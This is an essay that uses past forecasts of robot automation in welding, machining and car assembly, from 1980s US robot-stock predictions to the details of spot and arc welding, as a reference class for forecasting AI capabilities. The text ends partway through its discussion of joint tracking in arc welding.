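# What the uneven automation of skilled trades teaches about forecasting AI capabilities

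## The three trades and how forecasts of automation are judged

Since the 1950s, engineers, economists and government agencies have tried to forecast how far the automation of factory work would go and how soon, and their forecasts have often covered welding, machining and assembly. Enough time has passed to compare those forecasts with what happened. People are now making similar forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), and the old ones can serve as a reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which to estimate how a new one will turn out.

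The outcomes varied enormously, even within a single plant. A car plant presses sheet metal into panels, welds them into a body, paints it, and then fits nearly everything else, from the engine to the seats, in a stage called final assembly. Robots now do nearly all the welding on the body, while people still do most of the final assembly, a split that is decades old. Jürgens's *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers* puts the average American car plant of 1989 at 94 percent automation in the body shop and 1.5 percent in assembly. The most automated Japanese lines of 1993 averaged 91 percent in the body shop and 10 percent in assembly. Volkswagen made a determined effort to automate assembly at its main plant in Wolfsburg, reached about 30 percent in the 1990s, and was still at that level in 2012, when the data end. A consultant interviewed for Automotive Manufacturing Solutions'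 *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?* estimates 20 to 35 percent for Western Europe today. People do all the assembly even in BMW's brand-new plant in Debrecen, Hungary, so old buildings don't explain the low figures.

Engineers calculate these percentages by dividing the number of automated steps in a process by the total. They usually count only the main activity, such as welding in a body shop, and leave out maintenance, quality checks and the delivery of parts. A body shop that is 94 percent automated therefore still has people watching and repairing the machines.

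### What the three trades involve

A welder joins pieces of metal by melting them together. *Welders, Cutters, Solderers, and Brazers*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile of the occupation, includes duties that come before any welding, such as reading drawings, measuring parts and inspecting the metal. The welder then repeats one motion, drawing the torch steadily along a joint, while watching the molten metal and adjusting the heat, and may be stooping or reaching overhead on a scaffold. Spot welding on a car line is a much narrower job. Two electrodes squeeze overlapping sheets and pass a current through them at the same points on every car body. Other people have already done the measuring and positioning, so the job is almost pure repetition.

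Machinists cut metal to shape on lathes, milling machines and similar tools, sometimes to within a ten-thousandth of an inch. Power tools took over the physical effort of cutting long ago, and numerical control, in which coded instructions guide the machine tool, took over much of the steering. The machinist still reads the drawing, clamps and aligns the workpiece, adjusts the cutting tools, monitors their speed, and measures the finished part. Setup matters most when a shop makes only a few copies of a part. Ayres and Miller (1981) observed in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* that a skilled machinist could usually make a one-off piece more easily than work out how to make it again with a robot. The United States still had 288,300 machinist jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers*.

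An assembler puts parts together into a product. On a car line, the worker has about a minute per car, a pace that Ford settled on in the 1910s and that Jürgens says remains the benchmark. In that minute, the assembler might feed a bundle of wiring through the cabin and push its connectors into place. The car may be moving at the time. Body-shop lines stop while the robots work, but manual assembly lines move slowly and continuously, according to *Why robots are focusing on final assembly processes*, an article from the robot maker ABB. The worker inspects and corrects throughout, for example by noticing that a clip has not seated and pushing again, even though the motion looks repetitive from a distance. A machinist's set-up happens before the cut, so a machine can make the cut and leave the set-up to a person. The assembler's work is much harder to divide this way because the inspecting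 and correcting happen during the assembly itself.

### What a robot could do in 1980

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm that moves tools or parts through set motions in a factory. Ayres and Miller, of Carnegie Mellon University, classed it as a machine tool and warned readers not to picture the androids of *Star Wars*. Users could in principle reprogram the arm for an entirely new job, but Hunt and Hunt reported in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983) that few did, and that most robots ran the same program over and over.

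To program a robot, someone usually led the arm through the job by hand or with a control box while the controller stored the positions, which the arm then played back. The stored program contained the arm's path but no information about the part. Most robots had no sight or touch, so if a part arrived out of place or the wrong way round, the arm still went to the stored position and the job failed. Someone therefore had to specify every movement in advance and make the factory match the specification, typically with a fixture, a device that holds each part in the same known position.

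Ayres and Miller drew up a list of what buyers could get in 1980 and what researchers still wanted. These are the main entries:

| | On the market in 1980 | Sought for the future |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Teaching by demonstration and playback; large program memories | Programming away from the machine; learning from experience |
| Decision making | Choosing among stored programs; computer interpretation of sensor data | An internal model of the workplace |
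| Sensing | Two-dimensional vision in black and white; force sensing; limited speech input | Three-dimensional vision with grey levels and color; touch |
| Manipulation | Six controllable joints; positions repeatable to 0.3 mm; loads up to 150 kg | General-purpose hands; coordination between hands; greater accuracy |
| Mobility | Keeping pace with a moving workpiece | Self-navigating bases; walking |
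| Reliability | 400 hours between failures on average | Self-diagnosis of faults |

The middle column makes the robots then in factories look more capable than they were. Ayres and Miller added that industry had so far used very few sensors, and that very few installed robots were controlled by a general-purpose computer. The 0.3 mm figure measures how closely an arm returns to a point it has already learned, which doesn't help when the part is somewhere else. The 400 hours amount to about ten weeks of single shifts, on a line where one stopped machine can hold up the others.

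Ayres and Miller thought robots' limits in speed, strength and accuracy were temporary. They saw the need to specify a task in complete detail as a more fundamental limit, because most real tasks call for adjustments along the way. For example, picking standard parts out of a bin is trivially easy for a person but was extremely hard for a robot, which would have to recognize one part among many and work out how to grip it at whatever angle it lay. They also imagined telling a child to put a nut on a screw. The child would need no further instructions, but a robot of 1981 had to be told how to hold the nut, hold the screw, and bring the two together without hitting anything. The manipulation bottleneck is this difficulty in grasping, fitting and adjusting objects that vary, bend or resist.

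### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist also at Carnegie Mellon, gave the pattern its best-known form, called Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that engineers could fairly easily get a computer to match an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, but that giving it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around was hard or even impossible.

As evidence, Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that in the early 1970s, programs for pure reasoning performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. He attributed the difference to evolution, which had refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand.

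The paradox describes the robots of 1980 well but is much less reliable as a forecasting rule. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers talk about the tasks that fit and pass over those that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012.

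Spot welding also fits the rule poorly. It should have been hard to automate, because a person needs eyes and hands to do it, but it was among the first jobs automated. Engineers arranged the production line so that robots could weld without seeing. How much of a task a factory can fix in advance seems to predict automation better than how easily a person does the task.

### Four questions inside one forecast

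A forecast like "robots will take over assembly by 1990" combines four claims, any of which can be wrong: when a machine can do the task, when it becomes cheaper than people, how fast firms then buy it, and what happens to the jobs.

Technical feasibility means that a machine can do the task to the required quality and reliability, whatever the cost. A laboratory demonstration does not establish this, since a robot that fits the part nine times in ten is too unreliable for a line that makes a car a minute. Writers often judge feasibility and cost together. Hunt and Hunt wrote in 1983 that robots could not yet do most assembly tasks "with consistency in an industrial environment at a reasonable cost". Only consistency concerns feasibility, so a reader checking the claim later would want to know whether consistency or cost was the obstacle.

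A firm reaches the cost threshold when automating a task costs less than paying people to do it. Firms reach it at different times, depending on their wages and on how many identical parts they make. Ayres and Miller thought robots were generally too expensive for both custom work and mass production. In custom work, programming the robot took longer than the job itself. In mass production, purpose-built machinery was faster, since robots of the day worked at about human speed. Besides the price of the robot arm, a firm must pay the integration cost, which covers design, tooling, fixtures, safety equipment, programming and the output lost while the line starts up. Firms commonly summarize the decision as a payback period, the installation cost divided by the yearly net saving, so a $100,000 installation that saves $50,000 a year pays back in two years.

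Crossing the threshold somewhere does not mean that everyone buys. A few firms try the machine, others watch them and follow, and eventually the supply of likely buyers runs low. Plotted against time, the share of firms using the technology traces an S. Take an invented case in which 1,000 plants could all profit from a certain robot, and suppose that adoption follows the logistic curve, the usual formula for such an S:

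plants using the robot = 1,000 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.4 × (year − 12)))

| Year | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants using the robot | 8 | 39 | 168 | 500 | 832 | 961 |

A forecaster in year 4 has very little to go on, and two forecasters who both have the facts right up to then can reach very different results. Extending the first four years as a straight line, at about 8 plants a year, gives roughly 100 plants by year 12, a fifth of the true number. Extending the growth rate instead, nearly fivefold every four years, gives about 900 by year 12 and more than 4,000 by year 16, although there are only 1,000 plants in total.

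The adoption lag is the time between when a technology first pays off somewhere and when most firms that could benefit are using it. In the invented case it is about 12 years, if the robot first paid off in year 0, but it can be far longer. Numerically controlled machine tools went on sale in the mid-1950s, and about 25 years later they made up only 3 to 4 percent of American metal-cutting machine tools, according to Hunt and Hunt. Adoption fell short of forecasts partly because forecasters had set the top of the S too high. They expected the technology to pay wherever anyone cut metal, but it paid mainly where the work called for great precision or medium-sized batches.

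Displacement is the removal of tasks or jobs by machines, and it can happen without layoffs. Hunt and Hunt used a deliberately unrealistic calculation to show how much displacement and layoffs can differ. If American manufacturers had kept output fixed at its 1978 level while output per worker rose 2.1 percent a year, 4.6 million of their 20.5 million jobs would have disappeared by 1990. But output does not normally stay fixed, and growing demand creates work as productivity removes it. Even where robots did remove jobs, Hunt and Hunt expected ordinary turnover to absorb most of the loss. They worried instead that young people looking for a first factory job would find nobody hiring.

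Forecasters who disagree are often answering different questions. Ayres and Miller asked firms that used robots how much of the work in various occupations a robot could do, and used the replies to estimate how many workers robots could in theory replace. Hunt and Hunt complained that this was displacement "at some undefined point in the future". They instead estimated job losses from the number of robots they expected American firms to have by 1990. Robot counts and employment figures for 1990 could show whether Hunt and Hunt's forecast was right, but could provide very little evidence about Ayres and Miller's estimate.

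## American robot forecasts of the early 1980s

Hunt and Hunt forecast that the United States would have 50,000 to 100,000 industrial robots in 1990. They wanted to counter what they saw as media hype, and most of the other forecasters they surveyed expected even more robots. Even the low end of Hunt and Hunt's range was too high, since the country had about 37,000 robots in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*.

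### Where the numbers came from

Forecasters had little data to work with. The government kept no statistics on robots. The Robot Institute of America, a trade association, estimated that American factories had 4,700 at the end of 1981. Hunt and Hunt added their own estimate of 1982 sales and got a total of 6,800 to 7,000. Earlier counts were less reliable. In the estimates from the 1970s that Ayres and Miller collected, the total drops from 2,400 in 1977 to 1,600 in 1978, presumably because two sources counted differently.

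Most of the forecasts started from sales. Laura Conigliaro, who followed the industry for the investment firm Prudential-Bache, expected American firms to buy 31,350 robots in 1990, which would bring the total to about 122,000. Paul Aron of Daiwa Securities expected them to buy 21,575. Hunt and Hunt extrapolated from Aron's sales figures for 1980, 1985 and 1990 to estimate a stock of 94,000 to 95,000 robots.

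Joseph Engelberger, president of Unimation, then the country's leading robot maker, thought the industry would grow by 35 percent a year and might sell 40,000 robots in 1990. At that growth rate, total sales through 1990 would be about 154,000 (40,000 in 1990, 29,600 in 1989, 21,900 in 1988, and so on), close to the 150,000 that Hunt and Hunt list as his forecast. Almost half of those sales would have come in 1989 and 1990.

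The University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions separately over several rounds in the hope that their answers converge. Between 36 and 60 people took part, as many as 90 percent of them from companies that used robots. They forecast sales of nearly $2 billion in 1990 or 1991, and Hunt and Hunt converted this into a number of robots. The panel expected 40 percent of robot sales to go into larger systems, where the robot made up only 30 percent of the cost, so almost half of the $2 billion would pay for other equipment. The remaining $1 billion would buy 33,333 robots at $30,000 each. These figures were loose, as Hunt and Hunt put the resulting stock at 150,000 in their table but only at "well over 100,000" in their text.

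The trade association surveyed the industry and forecast 75,000 to 100,000 robots. This was lower than the forecasts from Conigliaro and the Delphi panel, even though the association had an obvious interest in a high number. Robot makers complained to Hunt and Hunt about "off-the-wall" predictions in the press.

Hunt and Hunt made their own forecast by estimating how many robots would do each of five kinds of work, first in car plants and then in all other factories, and adding up the results. They assumed economic growth of about 2 percent a year for their low figure and 3.5 percent for their high figure, with no technical breakthrough in either case. For car plants, they started from the companies' announced plans, which came to nearly 20,000 robots, and allowed about 25 percent either way. Few other firms had announced plans, so they relied mostly on judgment for their estimate of 35,000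 to 75,000 robots in the rest of manufacturing.

They also gave good reasons for caution. Small firms would not risk their survival on a robot, and hardly any engineers had worked with one. When one company advertised for an engineer with robotics experience, only one applicant had any.

### Forecasts against counts

Later estimates of the robot stock, nearly all from the same trade association, show roughly how late each forecast came true. The association put the stock at 53,000 in late 1994, according to WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995), and at about 110,000 after the 2000 sales year, according to Assembly's *North American robot suppliers almost set sales record*. Since North American firms ordered 12,744 robots in 2000, the American stock probably passed 100,000 in 1999 or 2000. American Machinist reported about 144,000 after 2004, and Assembly's *Robotics industry had a record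 2005* gives 158,000 a year later.

| Forecaster | US robots forecast for 1990 | Forecast divided by 1991 count | When the US got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000 to 100,000 | 1.4 to 2.7 | 1994 (low), about 2000 (high) |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000 to 100,000 | 2.0 to 2.7 | Late 1990s (low), about 2000 (high) |
| Aron | 94,000 to 95,000 | 2.5 to 2.6 | About 1999 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 3.3 | Between 2001 and 2004 |
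| Michigan Delphi survey | 150,000 | 4.1 | 2005 |
| Engelberger | 150,000 | 4.1 | 2005 |

The sales forecasts were less accurate than the stock forecasts. Aron, the most cautious of the sales forecasters, expected Americans to buy more robots in 1990 than North American firms ordered in 2005, when orders reached a record 18,228.

The error looks much smaller when expressed as an annual growth rate. Growth from 7,000 robots at the end of 1982 to 37,000 works out to 23 percent a year if the 37,000 describes the end of 1990, or 21 percent if it describes September 1991, when the newspaper printed it. Hunt and Hunt had forecast 30 to 40 percent, though their minimum of 50,000 robots by the end of 1990 required only about 28 percent. A shortfall of five percentage points a year, compounded over eight years, left the total a quarter below that minimum.

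They calculated that 6,800 robots would become about 55,000 in eight years at 30 percent annual growth and 100,000 at 40 percent, and because the result was so sensitive to the growth rate, they refused to give a single figure. Their range still seems to have been too high, and they didn't make full use of evidence from earlier in the same book on how quickly two comparable technologies had spread. The number of digital computers in the United States grew by about 26 percent a year from 1961, when annual shipments were about as large as robot shipments in 1981, to 1979. The number of numerically controlled machine tools grew by about 15 percent a year from 1965 to 1981. Applied to 7,000 robots, those rates give about 44,000 and 21,000 for 1990, and the actual figure fell between them.

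Hunt and Hunt presented the computer figure as a warning to people who expected faster growth from robots, but their own forecast also assumed faster growth. The two analogies together would have been more accurate than every forecast in the table, although two is a very small reference class and a different pair might have been badly wrong.

At the end of 1986, Hunt and Hunt's upper forecast of 100,000 robots by 1990 still looked accurate, and their lower forecast looked far too low. The trade association counted shipments of 3,060 robots in 1983, 5,137 in 1984, 6,209 in 1985 and 6,219 in 1986, according to the Chicago Fed's *Robots* (1987). Added to the 7,000 already in place, these bring the total to about 27,600 at the end of 1986, assuming that firms scrapped and exported few robots. That is growth of 41 percent a year, slightly more than the country needed to reach 100,000 by 1990.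 By the same rough estimate, the stock then grew by fewer than 10,000 in nearly five years.

### The plan at General Motors

Much of the early growth came from one customer. General Motors (GM) had drawn up a plan for its robots by type of work, which Hunt and Hunt reproduced:

| Robots in use at GM | 1980 (actual) | 1983 | 1985 | 1988 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding | 138 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 2,500 | 2,700 |
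| Painting | 47 | 300 | 650 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Assembly | 17 | 675 | 1,200 | 3,200 | 5,000 |
| Machine loading | 68 | 200 | 1,200 | 2,600 | 4,000 |
| Parts transfer | 32 | 125 | 250 | 500 | 800 |
| Total | 302 | 2,300 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 |

GM planned to install nearly two-thirds of these robots, and three-quarters of the assembly robots, after 1985. Hunt and Hunt inferred that the assembly figure depended on technical advances, on reorganizing the factory floor, or both. They still let the carmakers' plans strongly influence their own forecast for the industry.

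For a few years GM was ahead of its plan for robots. Armstrong and Shah recount in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* that in 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, where 4,000 robots would run production. That was more than half as many robots as the whole country had at the time. In the September 1985 Los Angeles Times article *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*, the manager who coordinated GM's robot purchases said the company would have about 10,000 robots by the end of the year, counting those on order. GM had planned for 5,000. He also said GM had raised an earlier estimate of 20,000 robots by 1990.

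But GM cancelled robots that were still on order. How many it had in 1990 is unclear, though 14,000 seems unlikely. In *Robots unduly maligned*, Land reported an estimate in 1988 of 7,000 robots in the entire American and Canadian car industry. Even if that figure was a year or two old, it is hard to reconcile with GM's plan to have 10,000 of its own by then.

### The slump after 1985

Tech Monitor reported in 1987 that GM accounted for about 40 percent of the American robot market. GM's change of mind was therefore enough to stop the market growing. GMF Robotics, which GM owned jointly with the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, was the most exposed supplier. It had made about 70 percent of its 1984 sales to GM and was aiming for sales of $500 million a year by 1990. Carmakers then withdrew $90 million in orders, citing slow sales and a shortage of cash. GMF's revenue fell to $103 million in 1987,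 about the same as in 1984, and had recovered only to $223 million by 1990.

General Electric, IBM and Westinghouse all announced plans to make robots around the time Hunt and Hunt were writing, but they gave up, and by 1987 all three were missing from the industry's trade show. The industry lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989, according to the *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* by BXA, a bureau of the Commerce Department. Jeff Burnstein, who joined the trade association in 1983 and later ran its parent body, told LaWell in *That Was Then* (2017) that "people left us for dead for a while". He said the industry did not reach the numbers once expected of it until 2005, which agrees with the count for that year.

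American manufacturing output rose 4.6 percent in the year to August 1987, according to the Chicago Fed letter that describes the robot makers' troubles, so weak demand for manufactured goods in general doesn't explain the slump. The letter puts more weight on the problems factories had after delivery. They had unforeseen trouble getting the machines to work, which reduced the productivity gains, and carmakers in particular were struggling with the new technology. The letter also faults the robot makers for selling complicated, expensive machines that needed frequent maintenance, when simpler ones from Japan and Europe would do. BXA makes the same criticism, and adds that American factories had plenty of unskilled and semi-skilled workers who cost less than robots.

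Another explanation, common in the robot industry, was that American manufacturers were too conservative. That may be true of the thousands of firms that never bought a robot, but it is hard to apply to GM, which ordered robots faster than it had planned and cut back only after trying to use them.

The failure of American robot makers exaggerates the fall in adoption, because many of their customers had switched to imports. Shipments of American-made robots fell from $225.5 million in 1984 to $150.6 million in 1989, while imports rose from $88.4 million to $181.4 million. Total spending was therefore roughly flat, going from about $314 million to $332 million (leaving out exports). The forecasts were still wrong, since Engelberger's, for example, required sales to grow by more than a third every year.

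Robots also became much cheaper during these years, but the boom did not return. GMF's president said in the Los Angeles Times (1991) that they cost a third to half as much as in 1982. Forecasters had warned that lower robot prices might not help much, because the robot itself was usually less than half the cost of an installation. Prices fell 40 percent from 1990 to 1999, while American manufacturers' labor costs rose by over 30 percent, according to *Robot orders rocket to an all time high* (2000). Relative to labor, robots cost less than half as much in 1999 as in 1990. North American orders rose 60 percent in 1999 alone, about when the stock finally reached 100,000.

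### What the robots were used for

GM's planners expected the uses of the company's robots to change as quickly as their total number. Welding and painting accounted for about 60 percent of GM's robots in 1980. The planners expected that share to fall to 30 percent by 1990, when assembly would be the largest use at 36 percent. GM's head of robotics said much the same in *Assembly and machine loading will dominate General Motors robotics programme* (1981), and the Delphi panel thought assembly would rise from fourth to second place among robot uses in the car industry.

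Hunt and Hunt were more careful. For American manufacturing as a whole they forecast these shares for 1990:

| Work | Low forecast (50,000 robots) | High forecast (100,000 robots) |
|---|---|---|
| Loading and unloading machines | 45% | 42% |
| Assembly | 18% | 24% |
| Welding | 17% | 14% |
| Painting | 10% | 8% |
| Other, including parts transfer and inspection | 9% | 12% |

Later descriptions of robot use provide a check on how the forecasts ranked the uses, but not on their percentages. According to the Chicago Fed, carmakers in 1987 were using robots for painting and welding and, "to a lesser degree, assembly". BXA's 1991 list of the main uses in car plants had welding, painting and material handling, but not assembly. So assembly, which GM had expected to be its leading use in 1990, was at best a minor one. Hunt and Hunt's forecast that machine loading would rank first held up better.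 In the trade association's report on orders for 2000, the largest category was material handling, which covers moving and loading parts. Assembly was among the areas showing strong growth, ten years after GM had expected it to lead.

The forecasters also expected most robots to go to factories outside the car industry. Hunt and Hunt forecast that other kinds of factory would have 70 to 75 percent of the robots in 1990, and the Delphi panel expected carmakers to take less than a quarter of shipments through 1985. But American Machinist reported that carmakers and their suppliers placed 68 percent of North American robot orders in 2003 and 64 percent in 2004. Orders in one year are not the same as robots in use, but those shares are far too high for an industry that was expected to be a minority customer by 1990. Hunt and Hunt had warned that a robot application that works in one industry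 usually needs adapting before it works in another.

### The Carnegie Mellon survey

Ayres and Miller avoided most of these problems by surveying robot users about occupations instead of forecasting sales. The companies estimated what percentage of jobs in each occupation robots already on the market could do, and what percentage future robots with rudimentary sight or touch could do. Sixteen companies replied, though some did not answer for every occupation, and Ayres and Miller weighted the answers by company size.

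| Occupation | Robots of 1981: average (range) | Robots with simple senses: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Production painters | 44% (30–100%) | 66% (50–100%) |
| Welders and flame cutters | 27% (10–60%) | 49% (10–90%) |
| Operators of numerically controlled machines | 20% (10–90%) | 49% (30–90%) |
| Inspectors | 13% (5–25%) | 35% (5–60%) |
| Assemblers | 10% (3–20%) | 30% (20–50%) |

The companies' estimates varied widely, partly because a job title covers different work in different factories. One company thought robots with sensors could do a tenth of its welders' jobs, while another thought they could do nine-tenths. On average, though, companies that had used robots correctly rated painting and welding as much easier to automate than assembly.

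Ayres and Miller applied the averages to employment in metalworking, where nearly all the users were, and estimated that existing robots could replace almost half a million workers and robots with senses could replace a million. They then extended the results to similar jobs in the rest of manufacturing, which raised the totals to 1 million and 3 million, out of about 8 million operatives, the semi-skilled workers who run machines and assemble products. Two-thirds of the larger total therefore came from industries with hardly any experience of robots. Hunt and Hunt doubted that production methods were so similar across industries.

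Ayres and Miller thought this theoretical replacement of 3 million workers would take at least twenty years, but they set no deadline. Hunt and Hunt assumed that each robot displaced about two workers. At that rate, the 158,000 robots of 2005 would have displaced about 316,000 workers after twenty-four years, roughly a tenth of the 3 million.

Ayres and Miller did give a date for one claim, writing that it was "conceivable" that more sophisticated robots would replace almost all manufacturing operatives by 2025. This did not happen, since people still do most of the final assembly of cars. The survey gave little support for the claim, since its respondents thought that even robots with senses could do only 30 percent of assemblers' jobs. The claim depended on a further generation of robots that the companies had not been asked about.

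Ayres and Miller were right that robots were less likely to replace skilled workers in the near future. The United States still employed more than a quarter of a million machinists in 2025. Their advice that young people learn skills "other th[a]n welding, machining, and other operative tasks" was less sound, because someone who took up machining at 20 in 1981 would have been 64 in 2025, when employers were still hiring machinists.

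### Claims of millions of jobs

Newspapers, magazines and politicians used much larger numbers. Friedrich (1980), in *The Robot Revolution*, a *Time* cover story, told readers that robots were already transforming the way the world works, when the country had about 4,000 of them. Hunt and Hunt collected several predictions from the next two years:

- Pat Choate, in a study of the American workforce, wrote that robots and foreign competition would probably displace 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers and a similar number of service workers, many of them by the late 1980s.
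- Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole predicted as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990.
- *Newsweek* printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be making robots by 1990.
- The Secretary of Labor, Raymond Donovan, said that by 1990 half the workers in any factory might be engineers, technicians and other white-collar specialists.

These forecasts were doubtful even before 1990. Choate's upper figure exceeded the 14.3 million production workers in American manufacturing in 1980. The most optimistic people in the robot industry expected no more than 150,000 robots, so Cetron and O'Toole's forecast implied ten technicians per robot. The predicted 800,000 robot makers would have outnumbered all the workers in the American motor vehicle industry. BXA found 1,345 people working for the surviving robot manufacturers in 1989.

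Some official forecasts were restrained. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), written for Congress, concluded that automation would not cause massive changes in national employment during the 1980s, and that factories without production workers would remain a remote possibility for at least 10 to 15 years. Hunt and Hunt reached a similar conclusion by multiplying their robot forecast by two workers per robot, which gave 100,000 to 200,000 displaced jobs by 1990. With the actual count of 37,000 robots, the same calculation gives about 74,000. Their overestimate strengthened their conclusion, because they had argued that even the higher number of robots would not cause mass unemployment.

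## Welding on car bodies and everywhere else

Carmakers automated nearly all their body welding within about twenty years of first trying robots. People still do much of the welding by hand in shipyards, on building sites and in small workshops, although experts in the late 1970s expected robots that could see a joint to be on sale within a few years. Car bodies need mostly spot welds, while most other steel products need arc welds, which are far harder for a robot without sensors.

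### Spot welding

To make a spot weld, a welding gun squeezes two or more overlapping metal sheets between a pair of copper electrodes and passes a current of about 10,000 amperes through them. The current meets the most resistance where the sheets touch, so the metal melts there first. After a fraction of a second the gun switches off the current, but it keeps squeezing while the molten metal sets into a disc a few millimeters wide. Then it opens and moves to the next point.

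The heat in a spot weld equals the current squared, times the resistance, times the duration. With 10,000 amperes, a resistance of 0.0001 ohms and 0.2 seconds, that comes to 2,000 joules. The sheets at each point have the same thickness on every car, so engineers can choose the current, time and squeezing force in advance, and nobody has to watch the metal melt. The squeezing also closes small gaps between the sheets, and gaps cause much of the trouble in arc welding.

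A robot without senses could therefore do the job, as long as every body stopped in the same place. *NBS/RIA Robotics Research Workshop* (Evans, Albus and Barbera, 1978) describes how American car plants arranged this. Earlier stations on the line made just enough welds to hold the body together. The body then moved to a "respot" line, where conveyors, jigs and clamps held it in a known position while robots made the remaining welds.

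Spot welding suited robots in other ways. A spot-welding gun with its cables could weigh more than 50 kg, so plants hung it from an overhead balancer and a worker hauled it from point to point. The larger robots of 1980 could carry it easily. A car body also has several thousand spot welds, and a plant that makes a car a minute repeats each one 480 times in an eight-hour shift. Breakdowns were easy to cover, too. Hunt and Hunt mention that some lines had one or two spare robots at the end to take over if another failed.

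General Motors installed its first industrial robot in 1961, but used it to unload a die-casting machine. It put robots on a spot-welding line at its Lordstown, Ohio, plant in 1969, and European and Japanese carmakers followed in the 1970s. By 1979 American industry had widely accepted spot-welding robots, according to a workshop of robot makers, users and researchers whose proceedings the National Bureau of Standards published in 1981. There were still not many of them, though, and GM had only 138 welding robots of any kind in 1980.

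Jürgens reports that by 1989 the average American body shop was 94 percent automated. The robots' share was probably lower, because the figure covers all automatic machines, including older ones that pressed many fixed electrodes onto a panel at once. Each of those older machines fitted only one model of car, so carmakers had good reason to replace them with reprogrammable robots.

Experts overestimated how much spot welding needed vision. Participants in the 1977 workshop that Evans and colleagues describe ranked simple vision (detecting edges, holes and corners) as the most valuable sensor for spot welding. They also thought that about half of spot-welding tasks required the robot to follow a moving line. A robot then cost $60,000 to $65,000, and a plant spent another $20,000 to $25,000 on equipment to hold the car body in position. Participants thought simple vision would justify a price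 of $7,200, much less than the cost of the positioning equipment that a camera might replace.

But a camera would have had to survive sparks, smoke, oil, heat and electrical noise, and Ford had already found that sensors that touched the car wore out. When a similar group met in 1979, its members disagreed about whether spot welding needed sensors, and one called them "largely unnecessary". Carmakers kept their fixtures and stopped the line while the robots worked. A forecaster who assumed that robots needed vision to weld car bodies would have predicted their use years too late.

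### Arc welding

In arc welding, an electric arc between an electrode and the two metal parts being joined melts their edges into a small pool. As the torch moves along the joint, the front of the pool melts new metal and the back hardens into the weld. In metal inert gas (MIG) welding, which is common in factories, the electrode is a wire that melts and adds metal to the pool as the torch feeds it out. In tungsten inert gas (TIG) welding, the electrode does not melt, and the welder adds metal separately if the joint needs it.

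The welder has to keep the pool the right size. Too much heat burns a hole through the metal, and too little joins the parts only at the surface. The depth of the weld, called penetration, largely determines its strength, but the welder usually can't see it from above. *Human Predictive Control of Welding Robot through Generative AI Enhanced Human-Robot Collaboration* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the central difficulty in automating arc welding, because sensors can't easily measure what the welder is trying to control. The pool also reacts slowly, because hot metal takes time to cool, so a person or computer that responds only to how the pool looks now will tend to correct too late or too much.

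The parts vary as well. Cutting and bending are never fully consistent, so the gap between two plates differs from one pair to the next and along the same joint. Suppose two plates 6 mm thick stand 1 mm apart. Filling the gap takes 6 cubic millimeters of metal per millimeter of weld, or 12 where the gap widens to 2 mm. A robot that moves at a fixed speed and feeds wire at a fixed rate deposits the same amount in both places. Where the gap is wider, a human welder slows down, weaves the torch from side to side, or goes over the joint again.

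Heat then moves the joint during the weld. Evans and colleagues mention displacements of inches in plates tens of feet long, so a path that was correct when the robot started may be wrong before it finishes. When the joint is vertical or overhead, gravity also tends to pull the molten metal out of it. A factory can often turn a part so that the joint lies flat, but nobody can turn a ship's hull or a pipe in a trench.

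Users at the 1979 workshop found that the main problem depended on the thickness of the metal. In sheet up to a quarter of an inch thick, welds are small and the robot has to find the joint very accurately. Thicker plate tolerates more error in the torch's position, but the robot must adjust its speed, voltage, wire feed and weaving to suit the gap. The users estimated that American industry spent more than 65 million working hours a year on MIG and TIG welding, and they thought adaptive robots could do a large part of that work.

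### Finding and following the joint

The oldest remedy, which worked for spot welding, is to make parts and jigs accurate enough for a robot to weld along a simple programmed path. Robot makers recommended this at the 1977 workshop. Factories that make large numbers of identical brackets, seat frames or exhaust parts can do this. But a fixture can't fill a gap that bad cutting has left, and clamps only partly stop the metal from moving as it heats. Each product also needs its own fixture.

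Touch sensing lets a robot find a part that has shifted. Before welding, the controller puts a low voltage on the welding wire and moves the arm slowly until the wire touches the metal and completes a circuit. A touch on each of three faces shows how far the part has moved in each direction, and further touches show whether it has turned. The controller then shifts the whole stored path to match. The search adds time to every part, and it ends before the arc starts, so it can't detect movement caused by the heat of welding. Thin overlapping sheets are also difficult because their edges give the wire little to touch.

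A robot can follow a joint during welding by using the arc as a sensor. The torch weaves across the joint while the power supply holds the voltage roughly constant, so the current rises when the torch gets closer to metal. In a V-shaped groove, the torch is closest to metal at the two sides. If the current peaks at 215 amperes on the left and 205 on the right, the torch is too far to the left, and the controller moves it back toward the middle. This method, called through-arc tracking, follows the joint as heat distorts it and needs no delicate equipment near the arc. It doesn't find the start of the joint or measure the gap reliably, and it works poorly on thin sheet, where there are no side walls to detect.

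Laser vision can measure the gap. A laser projects a line across the joint just ahead of the arc, and a camera views it from an angle. The line looks straight on a flat plate but bends or breaks at the joint, and software uses this change to calculate where the joint is and how wide the gap is. This is close to what welding users had asked for in 1979. They had also noticed that measuring the gap would not be enough, because the controller would then have to determine whether to change the wire feed, voltage, weaving or speed, or to call the operator.

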